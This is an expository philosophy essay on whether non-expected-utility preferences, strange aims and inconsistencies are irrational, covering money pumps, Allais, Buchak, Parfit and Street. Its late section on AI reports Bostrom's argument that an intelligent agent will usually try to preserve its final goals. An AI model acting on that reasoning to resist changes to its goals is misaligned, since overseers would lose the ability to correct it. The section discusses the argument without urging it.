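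Suppose a guest at a party would choose one glass of wine if she could choose any number, but always takes more rather than less when she has only two options. Her host offers her a glass and, if she accepts, a second. If she accepts the first, she will also take the second, so she will end up with either two glasses or none. She could stop at one glass, as she wants to, but her own choices prevent it. If she foresees this, she will gladly let the host limit her to one glass.

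Ahmed's definition allows some cycles. Suppose the academic, choosing from all the possible results at once, would be content with any of the three contracts but not with the full professorship minus $20. She can then refuse the dean's first offer because it leads to the one result she wouldn't accept. She will probably end up with the associate post, which she is content with. She would choose the full professorship minus $20 over the associate post if those were the only two options, but Ahmed sees no reason why she should compare only those two when others are still possible.

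Gustafsson would answer that they are the only two results the agent can expect, given what she knows about her later choices. If Ahmed is right, a cycle in an agent's preferences is not enough to show that it is irrational. We also need to know what it would choose from the whole set of options, and whether its choices along the way could prevent it from getting any of them.

### Options that an agent cannot compare

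Completeness is harder to defend. Suppose the owner of the Fabergé egg swaps it for the wedding album, then gives up the album and a dollar to get the egg back. She can't compare the album with the egg, whether or not she also loses a dollar, so neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up a dollar poorer. Unlike the academic, she had no preference for accepting these trades, so she was never forced to make them.

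Thornley proposes that she protect herself with a policy of never choosing anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. She can then swap the egg for the album, but she will refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Thornley argues that this policy will never require her to act against a preference if her definite preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she reasons backwards from the last one.

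Gustafsson has a longer scheme that is meant to force a loss. An exploiter offers to leave the owner alone for $1. If she keeps refusing, he offers the same for $2, then the album for nothing, and finally the album for $1. She might accept the final offer if she reached it, so to be safe she would take the free album first. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between the album and the egg minus $2, and might choose either. The only way to be sure of avoiding the egg minus $2 without giving up anything she prefers is to pay $1 at the start. Under Thornley's policy, however, she would never pay $1 for the album after refusing it for nothing, so she could refuse all four offers and keep the egg.

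In an online reply to a similar proposal, Gustafsson objected that an agent has no reason to rule out an option just because something better was available earlier. Once the owner holds the album, she can no longer get the egg without the charge. This may show that she is not rationally required to follow the policy. But she is allowed to follow it, and if she does, her incomplete preferences cost her no money. Money pumps therefore support completeness less strongly than they support the ban on cycles.

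Thornley was mainly criticising the claim, common in discussions of AI safety, that there are theorems stating that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose something worse than an available alternative. Thornley checked the theorems people cite and found that none of them states this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, establishes what follows from the axioms, but not that agents who break them will lose money. The money-pump arguments do reach that conclusion, but they need further assumptions, such as that an agent will ignore the options it has already turned down.

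Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms depend on completeness. This is true of his arguments for the full axioms, but his arguments against cycles of definite preference and against the Allais choices do not assume completeness.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, instead finds a gap in the money-pump argument for continuity. An agent that will not accept any risk of C, however small, will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, a 1% risk or a 0.001% risk. The benefit shrinks towards nothing while the payment stays the same, but each penny still buys some reduction in risk, so the agent is not guaranteed a loss. Gustafsson agrees that this is only almost a money pump, but still thinks such an agent is irrational. Logan, an extreme case, would give up all but a penny of his fortune to avoid a one in a trillion chance of having nothing.

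Bales also doubts that advanced AI systems would avoid every form of exploitation. Companies compete in ruthless markets, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even if every member's preferences are transitive. Presumably the cycles do little harm or voting has other advantages. An AI system loses nothing if no one ever exploits its preferences, and removing every inconsistency would take effort that could be spent improving it in other ways. Someone who wanted its money could also lie to it instead of exploiting its inconsistencies. Gustafsson can accept all this, because an inconsistency can be irrational even if it does little harm.

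### The Allais choices

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version in which someone draws a ball from an urn with 80 red balls, 19 green and one blue. A player chooses between A and B, and separately between C and D.

| Option | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
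| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people choose B over A, since they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. They also choose C over D, because C guarantees them £1,000. But red pays the same within each pair, and without the red column the two pairs are identical. No utility function of money fits both preferences, because choosing C requires 0.2 times the utility of £1,000 to be more than 0.19 times the utility of £1,200 plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing, while choosing B requires it to be less.

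Linda chooses B and D. Logan does too if he already has £100, but if he has only £10 he chooses A and C. Neither of them would ever choose B and C.

The textbook suggests checking whether the table leaves out something the player cares about. If she chooses D and the ball is blue, she will have lost an almost certain £1,000 and may feel terrible about it, whereas after choosing B she would have expected to get nothing. If the two results feel different to her, they are different outcomes, and her choices may not break the axiom. In another example, a mother would rather toss a coin for a treat than simply give it to either child, because she wants to be fair. A description that mentions only which child gets the treat omits her reason for tossing the coin. But as John Broome argued, if people may redescribe outcomes without limit, the axioms rule nothing out.

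### Caring about risk as well as money

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends the Allais choices without redescribing the outcomes. In her theory, an agent has beliefs, a utility function and a separate attitude to risk. This attitude applies to a gamble as a whole and includes, for instance, how much the agent cares about the gamble's worst result compared with its best. It would explain the coffee drinker who would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but dislikes giving up a guaranteed minimum.

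To value a gamble, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight is the probability itself, the result is expected utility. A cautious agent might use the square of the probability instead.

Suppose a player values every pound equally, as Linda does, but uses squared probabilities. The worst result of D is nothing. She has a 99% chance of getting at least £1,000, which adds 0.99² × 1,000, or 980, and a 19% chance of getting a further £200, which adds 0.19² × 200, or 7. D is therefore worth 987 to her, and C is worth 1,000. By the same method, B is worth 43 and A is worth 40, so she prefers C to D and B to A, as in the Allais choices.

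She would also refuse Linda's favourite game. A 60% chance of £200 is worth 0.6² × 200, or £72, to her, which is less than the £100 stake, and she would turn down smaller stakes too. So if Buchak is right that rational agents may differ in their attitudes to risk, someone can object to Linda's bets and still have a linear utility function. Buchak's theory doesn't count against Linda, though, because it also permits using the probability itself as the weight.

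A money pump can exploit this cautious player. Suppose she holds C, which pays £1,000 whatever colour the ball is. An exploiter asks for £10 to go away. If she refuses and the ball is not red, he will offer to swap her £1,000 for £1,200 if the ball is green and nothing if it is blue. Once she knows that the ball isn't red, she has a 95% chance of winning the swap, which is worth 0.95² × 1,200, or £1,083, to her, so she foresees that she would accept. Refusing to pay therefore leaves her with D, which is worth £987 to her, while paying leaves her with £990 for certain. She pays £10 to keep £1,000 that she could have kept for nothing by refusing both the demand and the swap.

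A defender of Buchak can reply that the player should choose a whole plan and stick to it. If she should judge the gamble as a whole, it may still matter after the draw that the ball could have been red and that she wanted a guaranteed £1,000. Gustafsson insists that only what can still happen should affect a choice. The two sides agree about the arithmetic, and the player is irrational only if Gustafsson is right about this.

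An argument in the appendix to Ahmed's paper gives a similar result. Suppose the player postpones her decision until she learns that the ball isn't red. She then faces the same choice in both games. If she takes the £1,000, she ends up with A in the first game, although she wanted B. If she takes the gamble, she ends up with D in the second, although she wanted C. Either way, she frustrates one of her own aims. Ahmed admits that it is odd for the definition to forbid these preferences while allowing cycles, which most people find more obviously wrong. The argument assumes that her choice after the draw cannot depend on what red would have paid.

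### Preferences that change as the date approaches

Preferences can also be consistent on each day but conflict across days. Suppose a woman can choose between £100 on a certain date and £110 the day after. To value a sum due in *d* days, she divides it by 1 + 0.2*d*, so its value falls quickly over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that.

| Days until the £100 is due | Value of £100 | Value of £110 a day later |
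|---|---|---|
| 30 | £14.29 | £15.28 |
| 10 | £33.33 | £34.38 |
| 5 | £50.00 | £50.00 |
| 0 | £100.00 | £91.67 |

A month in advance she prefers to wait for the £110. Five days before the first date she is indifferent, and after that she prefers the £100. If she starts with a claim to £100, she might pay 50p a month in advance to exchange it for the later £110, and then pay £5 on the day to change back. She would then have paid £5.50 to end up with her original claim. If she foresees this, she won't pay the 50p, but she will pay up to 99p for an exchange that she can't reverse.

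This is different from caring little about the future. Suppose another woman halves the value of any sum for each day she has to wait. She always prefers £100 to £110 a day later, whether the £100 would come today or in a month, because the £110 is worth the same to her as £55 on the earlier day. She may borrow at terrible rates and end up poor, but she will never pay to undo her own plan.

Ahmed makes a related point using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays but does care when Tuesday comes. Someone can exploit him by moving pain onto Tuesday in advance and moving it off again on the day. This wouldn't work if he still didn't care about the pain when Tuesday arrived. His preferences at different times conflict with each other, but neither set has to be inconsistent by itself.

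Logan would have the same problem if he cared only about his money right after the current bet, and then only about his money right after the next one. Before the first bet, he would give up £1 due after the second bet for a penny now, and he would later wish that he hadn't. If he always cares about his money at the end of the evening, he avoids this conflict.

### Gambles with infinite expected utility

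So far we have found no reason in the axioms to criticise Linda, or Logan as long as he is sure of keeping a penny. But both their utility functions are unbounded, meaning that enough money can raise their utility above any level, and this causes problems with gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.

In the St. Petersburg game, a player wins 2ⁿ dollars if a fair coin first lands heads on toss *n*. The chance of that is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible result adds $1 to the average payout. Because the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit, Linda would pay any price for a ticket, even though she has a 75% chance of winning $4 or less. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25.

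Linda's enthusiasm depends on prizes that no one could pay. If the bank has only $1,048,576, the prize for 20 tosses, and pays that amount for any longer run, the ticket is worth $21 to her.

Logan is much less keen on the ticket. The logarithm of 2ⁿ is *n* times the logarithm of 2, and the average of *n* over the possible results is 2. So if he had no other money, the ticket would be exactly as good for him as $4. If he had $100, he would pay up to about $7.80 for it.

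But someone can design a game for Logan too. According to Wikipedia's *St. Petersburg paradox*, Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that prizes can grow fast enough to make expected utility infinite for any unbounded utility function. For Logan, suppose the prize on toss *n* is *e* raised to the power 2ⁿ, where *e* is about 2.718. The first five prizes are about $7.39, $54.60, $2,981, $8.9 million and $79 trillion. Their logarithms are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so each possible result adds 1 to his expected utility, and the total is again infinite. Logan would give up a fortune of $1 million for this ticket, even though he would have an 87.5% chance of ending up with less than $3,000.

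The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry notes that the original game contains no formal contradiction and is a paradox only because it seems absurd to pay so much. But infinite values violate the axioms. Linda prefers a ticket to $100, and $100 to $1. Continuity requires some gamble between the ticket and $1 to be worse than $100, but even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the ticket has infinite expected utility. Maximising expected utility also gives her no reason to choose a ticket with a free dollar attached over an ordinary ticket, since both have the same infinite value.

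She can even lose money for certain. Once she has played, she holds some finite prize, perhaps $4 or $1 million. Whatever it is, she would give it back and pay $1 for a new ticket. She knows this before the first toss, so she can foresee ending up with a ticket just like her first one and $1 less.

### Infinitely many good bets

An endless series of ordinary bets can do similar damage. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin until it lands heads and offers Linda the following bets beforehand. Each bet has two possible results that matter, and its sums are four times as large as those in the previous bet.

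| Bet | She loses | She wins | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the first head comes on toss 1 | $3 if it comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 2 | $4 if it comes on toss 2 | $12 if it comes on toss 3 | $0.50 |
| 3 | $16 if it comes on toss 3 | $48 if it comes on toss 4 | $1.00 |

Linda likes every bet in the series. But suppose she accepts all of them. If the first head comes on toss 1, she loses $1. If it comes on toss 2, she wins $3 from the first bet and loses $4 on the second. If it comes on toss 3, she wins $12 and loses $16. She loses money whichever toss the first head comes on, and a head is certain to come eventually.

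The series of bets also works on Logan if the amounts are doublings of his money instead of dollars. The first bet would then halve his money if the head came on toss 1 and double it three times if the head came on toss 2. He too would like every bet, but accepting them all would guarantee that he lost at least half his money.

Vann McGee uses an argument of this kind to support a ceiling on utility. Each win is half as likely as the loss in the same bet, so it must be worth more than twice as much for the agent to accept. The next loss must be larger than that win, so the amounts of utility at stake more than double with each bet. If an agent's best and worst outcomes were only 100 units of utility apart, the series above would stop after the third bet, because the fourth would risk a loss of 64 units for a win of 192. A ceiling also gives every St. Petersburg ticket a finite value.

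But a ceiling on utility would change what the agent is willing to risk. Suppose a woman's utility is her wealth divided by the sum of her wealth and £1 million. It rises towards 1 but never reaches it, and is ½ when she has £1 million. She would rather have £1 million for certain than a 50% chance of having any sum, however large, and a 50% chance of having nothing. That preference may be sensible, but a person who didn't share it would need a reason to adopt it.

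Linda's defenders can reply that the infinite series causes the problem. If she considers the bets as a package, she will see that accepting all is worse than accepting none. Accepting the first ten is better than accepting none, accepting the first eleven is better still, and so on. No number is best, so whatever she does, she could have done better by her own standards.

Gustafsson describes a similar trap that does not need unbounded utility. Suppose an exploiter offers a woman 50p, then 25p, then 12.5p, and so on for ever, but if she never stops accepting, she must return everything and pay £1. Anyone who prefers more money to less would want each payment, even if their utility has a ceiling. Gustafsson answers that a woman who expected to accept every later payment would see that accepting the first would cost her £1, so she is not rationally required to accept them all. Wherever she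 stops, one more payment would have been better, but Gustafsson doesn't count missing a gain as being exploited.

This reply helps with endless series of offers, but not with a single St. Petersburg ticket, which causes trouble as soon as anyone offers it. It therefore matters a great deal whether such a ticket is possible. Gustafsson's principle requires preferences to be safe in every possible situation, so if the ticket could exist, Linda and Logan would both be irrational even if it didn't. Bales, who wants to predict how AI systems will behave, considers only finite series of decisions.

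Even if the argument for a ceiling succeeds, it does not support the usual complaints about Linda or Logan. Suppose Linda valued every pound equally up to £10³¹ and gained nothing from money beyond that. She would be safe from all these infinite gambles, but if she started with £1 and played 100 rounds of the 60% game, she would still stake everything every time. Logan, with the same ceiling, would still risk his 99p.

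## Can an aim be irrational in itself?

A critic could accept that Logan is consistent and plans well, and still think it foolish to care only about the logarithm of one's money. David Hume thought that reason could not support this complaint. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that someone who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched does not go against reason, and neither does someone who prefers a lesser good to one that they admit is greater.

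Hume believed that we can use reasoning only to find out what is true or false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way. A desire doesn't represent anything, so nobody can show that it is false.

Hume made an exception for desires that depend on a false belief. Suppose a man hoards money because he thinks rich people never fall ill. We can call his desire unreasonable, although Hume thought the fault, strictly speaking, lies in the belief. Once the man learns that the belief is false, his desire should fade without any argument about what is worth wanting. Hume also allowed criticism of someone who chooses a means that won't work, such as a useless medicine. Neither exception applies to Logan, because he knows the odds, his bets serve his aim, and he wants money for its own sake.

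### Economists and tastes

Economists usually follow Hume in practice. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, gives the example of Peter, who would rather have mouse droppings than carrots as a side dish. On the standard economic model, this preference is not irrational in itself. Peter is irrational only if he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy, because his choice then frustrates his own aim.

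In their 1977 article *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists should assume that tastes are stable and much the same in everyone, and explain differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and past experience. If someone listens to more and more music, for example, Stigler and Becker would say that practice has made her better at enjoying it, not that her tastes have changed. Their claim is different from Hume's, although they are often cited for the view expressed in their Latin title, that there is no arguing about tastes.

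An economist who took this advice would be reluctant to say that Linda and Logan want different things, and would look for a difference in their savings or prospects, like the future salary that could lead a young doctor to stake all her present funds. The advice is sensible for predicting behaviour, since unusual tastes can be used to explain any behaviour. But it doesn't show that an unusual taste is beyond criticism if somebody really has one.

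### A man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tried to describe a desire that depends on no false belief and is irrational anyway. His example is a man who cares greatly and equally about the pleasures and pains in every part of his future, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. If he needs an operation, he will choose a very painful one next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday.

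He knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. His indifference is simply a fact about him. It doesn't come from any confusion, and he doesn't think that suffering on a Tuesday pleases a god or builds character.

Parfit describes a man who prefers agony to mild pain only because the agony will be on a Tuesday. He argues that this is no reason to prefer it, and that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. Hume would ask which false belief the preference rests on. Parfit replies that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, so a desire can be irrational because it gives the person who has it no reason to act.

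Parfit does not object to strange desires in general. Some people love cold showers and others can't stand the sound of squeaking chalk, and he thinks that neither group can be irrational. He also accepts that someone might choose the worse of two pains as a penance or to become tougher. He even defends a whim imagined by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, wanting there to be parsley on the moon, since a person might simply like the idea. The man who ignores future Tuesdays has no such defence, because he treats equally bad pains differently based on their dates, which have nothing to do with how the pains feel.

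Other patterns of concern draw similarly arbitrary lines. Parfit describes a man who cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next year and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now. Another man gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his home, but gives nothing to those who live a mile and a quarter away. Parfit thinks both are irrational, although he doesn't say the same of people who care more about their own community.

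These men are imaginary, but many people care less about pains that are further away in time. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared the Tuesday case with people who postpone an ordeal even though they know the delay will make it worse. The later pain will be just as much theirs. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) observes that common sense accepts some ways of caring about time and rejects others, but that the distinction is surprisingly difficult to justify.

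### Street's defence

The philosopher Sharon Street replied to Parfit in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She argues that a person's reasons depend on what that person values, so if someone's values fit together perfectly, nothing outside those values can make them mistaken, however odd they are. She calls people with such odd but coherent values "ideally coherent eccentrics".

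Parfit's man is not a good example of an aim that is irrational in itself, because his preferences change every week. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that criticises Street's paper, reports that she describes him as a series of selves at war with one another, since on Tuesday he tries to cancel what he arranged on Monday. A follower of Hume can object to this conflict without objecting to what the man wants on either day, so his case doesn't settle whether an aim can be irrational in itself.

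A better example is a man who doesn't mind Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. According to the blog post, Street describes such a man, Indy, who goes through a regular psychological cycle, perhaps because of some peculiar evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he feels pain but isn't troubled by it, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. When we imagine Indy in detail, his preference for having operations on Tuesdays no longer seems crazy.

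The post objects that Indy may not be indifferent to Tuesdays at all. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. He seems to care about whether pain will make him suffer, and on Tuesdays it doesn't.

To test this, suppose a machine can produce any experience, including the belief that it is some other day. Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, during which he will think it is Wednesday and feel no detachment, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all. If he chooses the intense suffering, he really does have the strange preference, but he seems less reasonable.

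This is a good objection to using Indy as evidence, but it doesn't refute Street's view. She could say that a man who chooses the intense suffering is extremely strange but isn't making a mistake. She would then have to say the same about much nastier characters, including one of her own examples, a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who values torturing people above everything else. On her view, he may have no reason to stop. A reader of the philosophy blog exapologist (2013) notes that she seems to separate moral reasons from a person's reasons overall, which would let her call Caligula wicked without calling him irrational.

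### What Parfit and Street each assume

Parfit's view requires facts about what is worth wanting that don't depend on what anyone wants. Street had argued in 2006 that this is hard to believe, because evolution shaped what people value by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. It would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched such facts. Parfit's supporters can reply that we seem to know that agony is worth avoiding just by knowing what it is like, but this is the kind of knowledge Street is asking them to explain.

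*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, uses one of Street's examples to show that her own position also needs an assumption. Suppose a woman thinks that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that flying is the only way to do it, and that she has no reason at all to get on a plane. Street says that nobody can hold all three views at once in full awareness, because someone who did would not really value getting to Rome. It follows that the woman has a reason to fly by her own standards. From this, Street concludes that she actually has one.

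The handout accepts most of this reasoning but questions the last step. If Anna thinks Ben has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, then from Anna's point of view Ben has a reason to fly. But nobody would conclude from this that Ben actually has one, since Anna may be wrong about him. Street must therefore assume that people have an authority over their own reasons that they don't have over anyone else's. This may well be true, but it doesn't follow from what it means to value something.

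Linda's defenders make the same assumption if they say that nothing could be wrong with her aim because it is hers. They need to argue for that assumption, just as her critics need to argue that some things are worth wanting and others aren't.

Someone can agree with Street that reasons come from the agent's own point of view and still reject her conclusion. Walden contrasts her with Christine Korsgaard, who thinks that using practical reason at all commits us to Kant's Categorical Imperative, the rule that we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow. If Korsgaard is right, a perfectly coherent Caligula is impossible, because any agent who thinks through what his own choices commit him to will find that they commit him to moral duties.

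### Rome, home or the mountains

Many people agree with Hume that no single preference is irrational, but think that some combinations are, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) calls these people moderate Humeans. Extreme Humeans think that no combination of preferences is irrational either. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable.

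His example is a man called Maurice. Given a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays at home, because sightseeing bores him. Given a choice between Rome and a mountaineering trip, he picks Rome, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to home, so his preferences form a cycle.

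Maurice replies that staying at home after turning down Rome is different from staying at home after turning down the mountains, since only the second is cowardly. If we treat these as two outcomes, his preferences no longer form a cycle. He ranks home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and cowardly home last.

This seems a fair description of what Maurice cares about. But anyone can remove a cycle in the same way, by including the rejected option in the description of every outcome.

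| Choice offered | What Maurice takes | What Maurice turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home when he could have gone to Rome | Rome when he could have stayed at home |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome when he could have gone mountaineering | Mountaineering when he could have gone to Rome |
| Home or mountaineering | Mountaineering when he could have stayed at home | Home when he could have gone mountaineering |

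The table contains six outcomes, and each occurs in only one choice. A cycle requires the same outcome to occur in at least two choices, so when the outcomes are described this way, no series of choices between two options could violate transitivity. The tea drinker could use the same defence, and the requirement of consistency would then be as empty as the claim that everyone maximises some utility function.

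*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* reports Broome's solution, which is to count two outcomes as different only if something about them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is worth avoiding, Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home. If it isn't, he has to be indifferent between them, and his preferences form a cycle after all. But under this rule, some individual preferences are irrational whether or not they are consistent with others, while a moderate Humean is supposed to think that no individual preference is irrational.

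### How a Humean can answer Broome

A Humean could let Maurice's own concerns settle the matter. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends moderate Humeans along these lines, arguing that decision theory assumes a description of the choice that already includes whatever is relevant to the agent. If Maurice would be ashamed of avoiding the mountains, the two ways of staying at home are different for him. If the tea drinker doesn't care which drink she turned down, we should leave it out of the description of her outcomes, so her preferences are inconsistent.

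It is hard to find out what Maurice cares about. He can never choose between staying at home when the alternative is Rome and staying at home when the alternative is the mountains, because only one trip can be his sole alternative at a time. If a preference is just a tendency to choose, he has no preference between these outcomes. But if preferences are states of mind, what he says and whether he seems ashamed can give us evidence of them. A Humean who accepts this can still require consistency without judging whether cowardice is worth avoiding. On this view, though, someone who sincerely cared about every rejected option would never be inconsistent. Such people probably don't exist, and a Humean can reasonably accept that result if they do.

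Donald Davidson suggested a different way to justify consistency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Preferences*. If one stick is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third, or we would no longer understand what "longer" meant. Davidson thought the same was true of "preferred to". On this view, consistency is part of what it takes to have preferences at all, so someone who requires it isn't criticising anybody's taste. But we would still have to decide whether Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome, so Davidson's suggestion isn't enough by itself to answer Broome.

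The remaining option is to become an extreme Humean and stop objecting to cycles. This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it can no longer object to the tea drinker.

Linda and Logan don't need any of these defences, because their preferences are consistent even if we describe outcomes only by the amount of money in them. Broome's rule wouldn't count against them either. It concerns which differences a person may care about, and hardly anyone would call it irrational to care about the difference between £100 and £200. Linda and Logan disagree about how much that difference matters compared with other differences. If Broome's argument works, it rules out a general principle that their defenders might want to use, but it doesn't give their critics a specific objection to their preferences.

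### What a better-informed agent would want

Some philosophers have tried to criticise aims without saying which ones are worth having. They ask what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts and thought about them properly.

Richard Brandt developed a psychological version of this test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, his term for repeatedly and vividly reminding oneself of the relevant facts. Suppose a woman who went hungry as a child still can't bear to spend money, although she now has a large pension. If her anxiety fades whenever she thinks about the pension, and eventually disappears, Brandt would call her desire to hoard irrational. If the anxiety never fades, the desire passes the test.

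The test is useful because it covers more cases than Hume's exception. The woman has no false beliefs about her pension, but her desire comes from a fear that no longer fits her circumstances. However, vivid reflection can also change people's desires for bad reasons. Someone who keeps picturing what surgeons do might stop wanting an operation she needs, and that wouldn't show that wanting it was irrational.

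Michael Smith, in his version in *The Moral Problem* (1994), asks what an informed person would want if her desires were also coherent and unified, so that her general aims explained and supported her more particular ones. He expects that everyone who met these conditions would want the same things in the same circumstances. The man who ignores future Tuesdays might fail this test because he cares about pain in general but makes an exception that none of his other desires can explain.

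Parfit thinks that this criticism of the man already assumes that some things are worth wanting. *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010) quotes him as saying that a preference is arbitrary only if no facts give us a reason for it. Suppose one person cares about pain except on Tuesdays, and another cares about pain except when it is very mild. Both have a general rule with an exception. We think only the first exception is arbitrary, because we already believe that a pain's intensity matters and its date doesn't. If only coherence counted, this difference would be hard to explain.

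Parfit also objects to any test that relies only on ideal reflection. Suppose someone knows all the facts, thinks clearly, and would rather destroy the world than scratch his finger. If he had a machine that could destroy the world, the test would imply that using it was rational. A defender could reply that nobody who was thinking clearly would want this. If that is true by definition, the defender has already decided which desires are irrational and built that decision into the meaning of "clearly". If it is a prediction about people, it might be false. Even if it is true, Parfit thinks a complete theory should explain what would be wrong with the desire, instead of relying on nobody having it.

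He is probably right that these tests can't replace a view about what is worth wanting, but they can still be good evidence of what an actual person wants. If somebody gives up an aim as soon as she understands what achieving it would be like, she has good reason to think it wasn't what she wanted.

### Irrational or just unreasonable

Part of the disagreement is about the word "irrational". Parfit admits that he stretches it to cover any desire open to rational criticism, however mild. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Thomas Scanlon reserves it for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgements, such as someone who thinks she has compelling reason to see a doctor but doesn't intend to go. Someone who badly misjudges what matters may deserve criticism, but Scanlon wouldn't call her irrational for that alone.

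Many philosophers now separate structural rationality, which means having attitudes that fit together, from substantive rationality, which means wanting and believing what there is good reason to want and believe. Alex Worsnip defends the distinction in *Fitting Things Together* (2021) and thinks both are genuine kinds of rationality. His test for a structural failure is whether a person who has all the attitudes clearly in view would be disposed to give up at least one. Someone who wants to get to Rome, knows that she must fly and doesn't intend to fly will feel pressure to change her mind about something. The tea drinker should feel the same pressure when she sees her three preferences side by side.

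A man who calmly prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, and still prefers it when Tuesday comes, need not feel any pressure to revise his attitudes, even when he considers them all together. He is structurally rational, but if Parfit is right about pain, he is substantively irrational.

The distinction resolves part of the disagreement between Parfit and Scanlon, who could agree about everything the man has reason to do and differ only about whether to call him irrational. It doesn't resolve the disagreement between Parfit and Street. She denies that the man has any reason to prefer the mild pain if nothing he values supports it, and whether she is right doesn't depend on how we use the word "irrational".

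### Intelligence without good aims

People who worry about advanced AI often discuss aims much stranger than Linda's. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He argues for the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

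Bostrom worded the orthogonality thesis to avoid taking a position on whether Parfit's man is irrational. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, which is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. The man could be extremely good at getting what he wants whether or not his aim is irrational. The thesis could be true even if there are objective facts about what is worth wanting, and even if anyone who fully grasped those facts would act on them, because a very intelligent machine might lack the ability to grasp them.

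He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to have complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *The domain of orthogonality* also questions whether an agent that ignores future Tuesdays could always be good at pursuing its goals. Parfit's original example gives this doubt some support, because the man spends every Tuesday undoing his own plans, but a man who had the same preferences all week would not have that problem.

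*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that Bostrom's thesis assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, and that stories about machines turning the Earth into paperclips are therefore highly unrealistic. This may be a good reason to expect evolved creatures, and perhaps machines, to have such goals rarely. But Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, and he says giving a machine an arbitrary goal might be difficult in practice.

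Bostrom also argues that an intelligent agent will usually try to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Linda would therefore refuse to adopt Logan's utility function, even if everyone told her it was better. But if she had only £100 and no good bets ahead of her, and a donor offered her £1 million to take a pill that produced log utility, she should take it. Her reason for giving up her aim would come from the aim itself, so it would not show that anything was wrong with the aim. A donor could equally pay Logan to become more like Linda.

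### What each view implies about Logan

Suppose Logan always keeps at least a penny, so his preferences meet all the conditions of expected utility theory. He plans perfectly, knows the odds and cares only about the logarithm of his money at the end of the evening.

| View | Is Logan irrational? |
|---|---|
| Hume | No. His aim depends on no false belief, and his bets serve it. |
| Moderate Humeans | No. His preferences are also consistent. |
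| Street | No. He has no other values that count against his aim. |
| Brandt | Only if his aim would fade after repeated, vivid reflection on the facts. |
| Smith | Yes, if fully rational people would all want other things in his place. |
| Korsgaard | Yes. Practical reason commits him to moral duties that he ignores. |
| Scanlon | No, but his aim may deserve criticism. |
| Worsnip | Not structurally. Substantively he is, if there is good reason to care about other things. |
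| Parfit | Probably, in the broad sense that his desires are open to rational criticism. |
| Bostrom | The orthogonality thesis leaves this open, but Logan could be extremely intelligent. |

Logan has only one aim, and everything else he wants serves it, so his desires could hardly be more unified. He fails Smith's test only if Smith is right that all fully rational people would agree on what to aim for, and if they would agree on something other than maximising the logarithm of their money. Someone who doubts that they would agree has no reason to think Logan fails.

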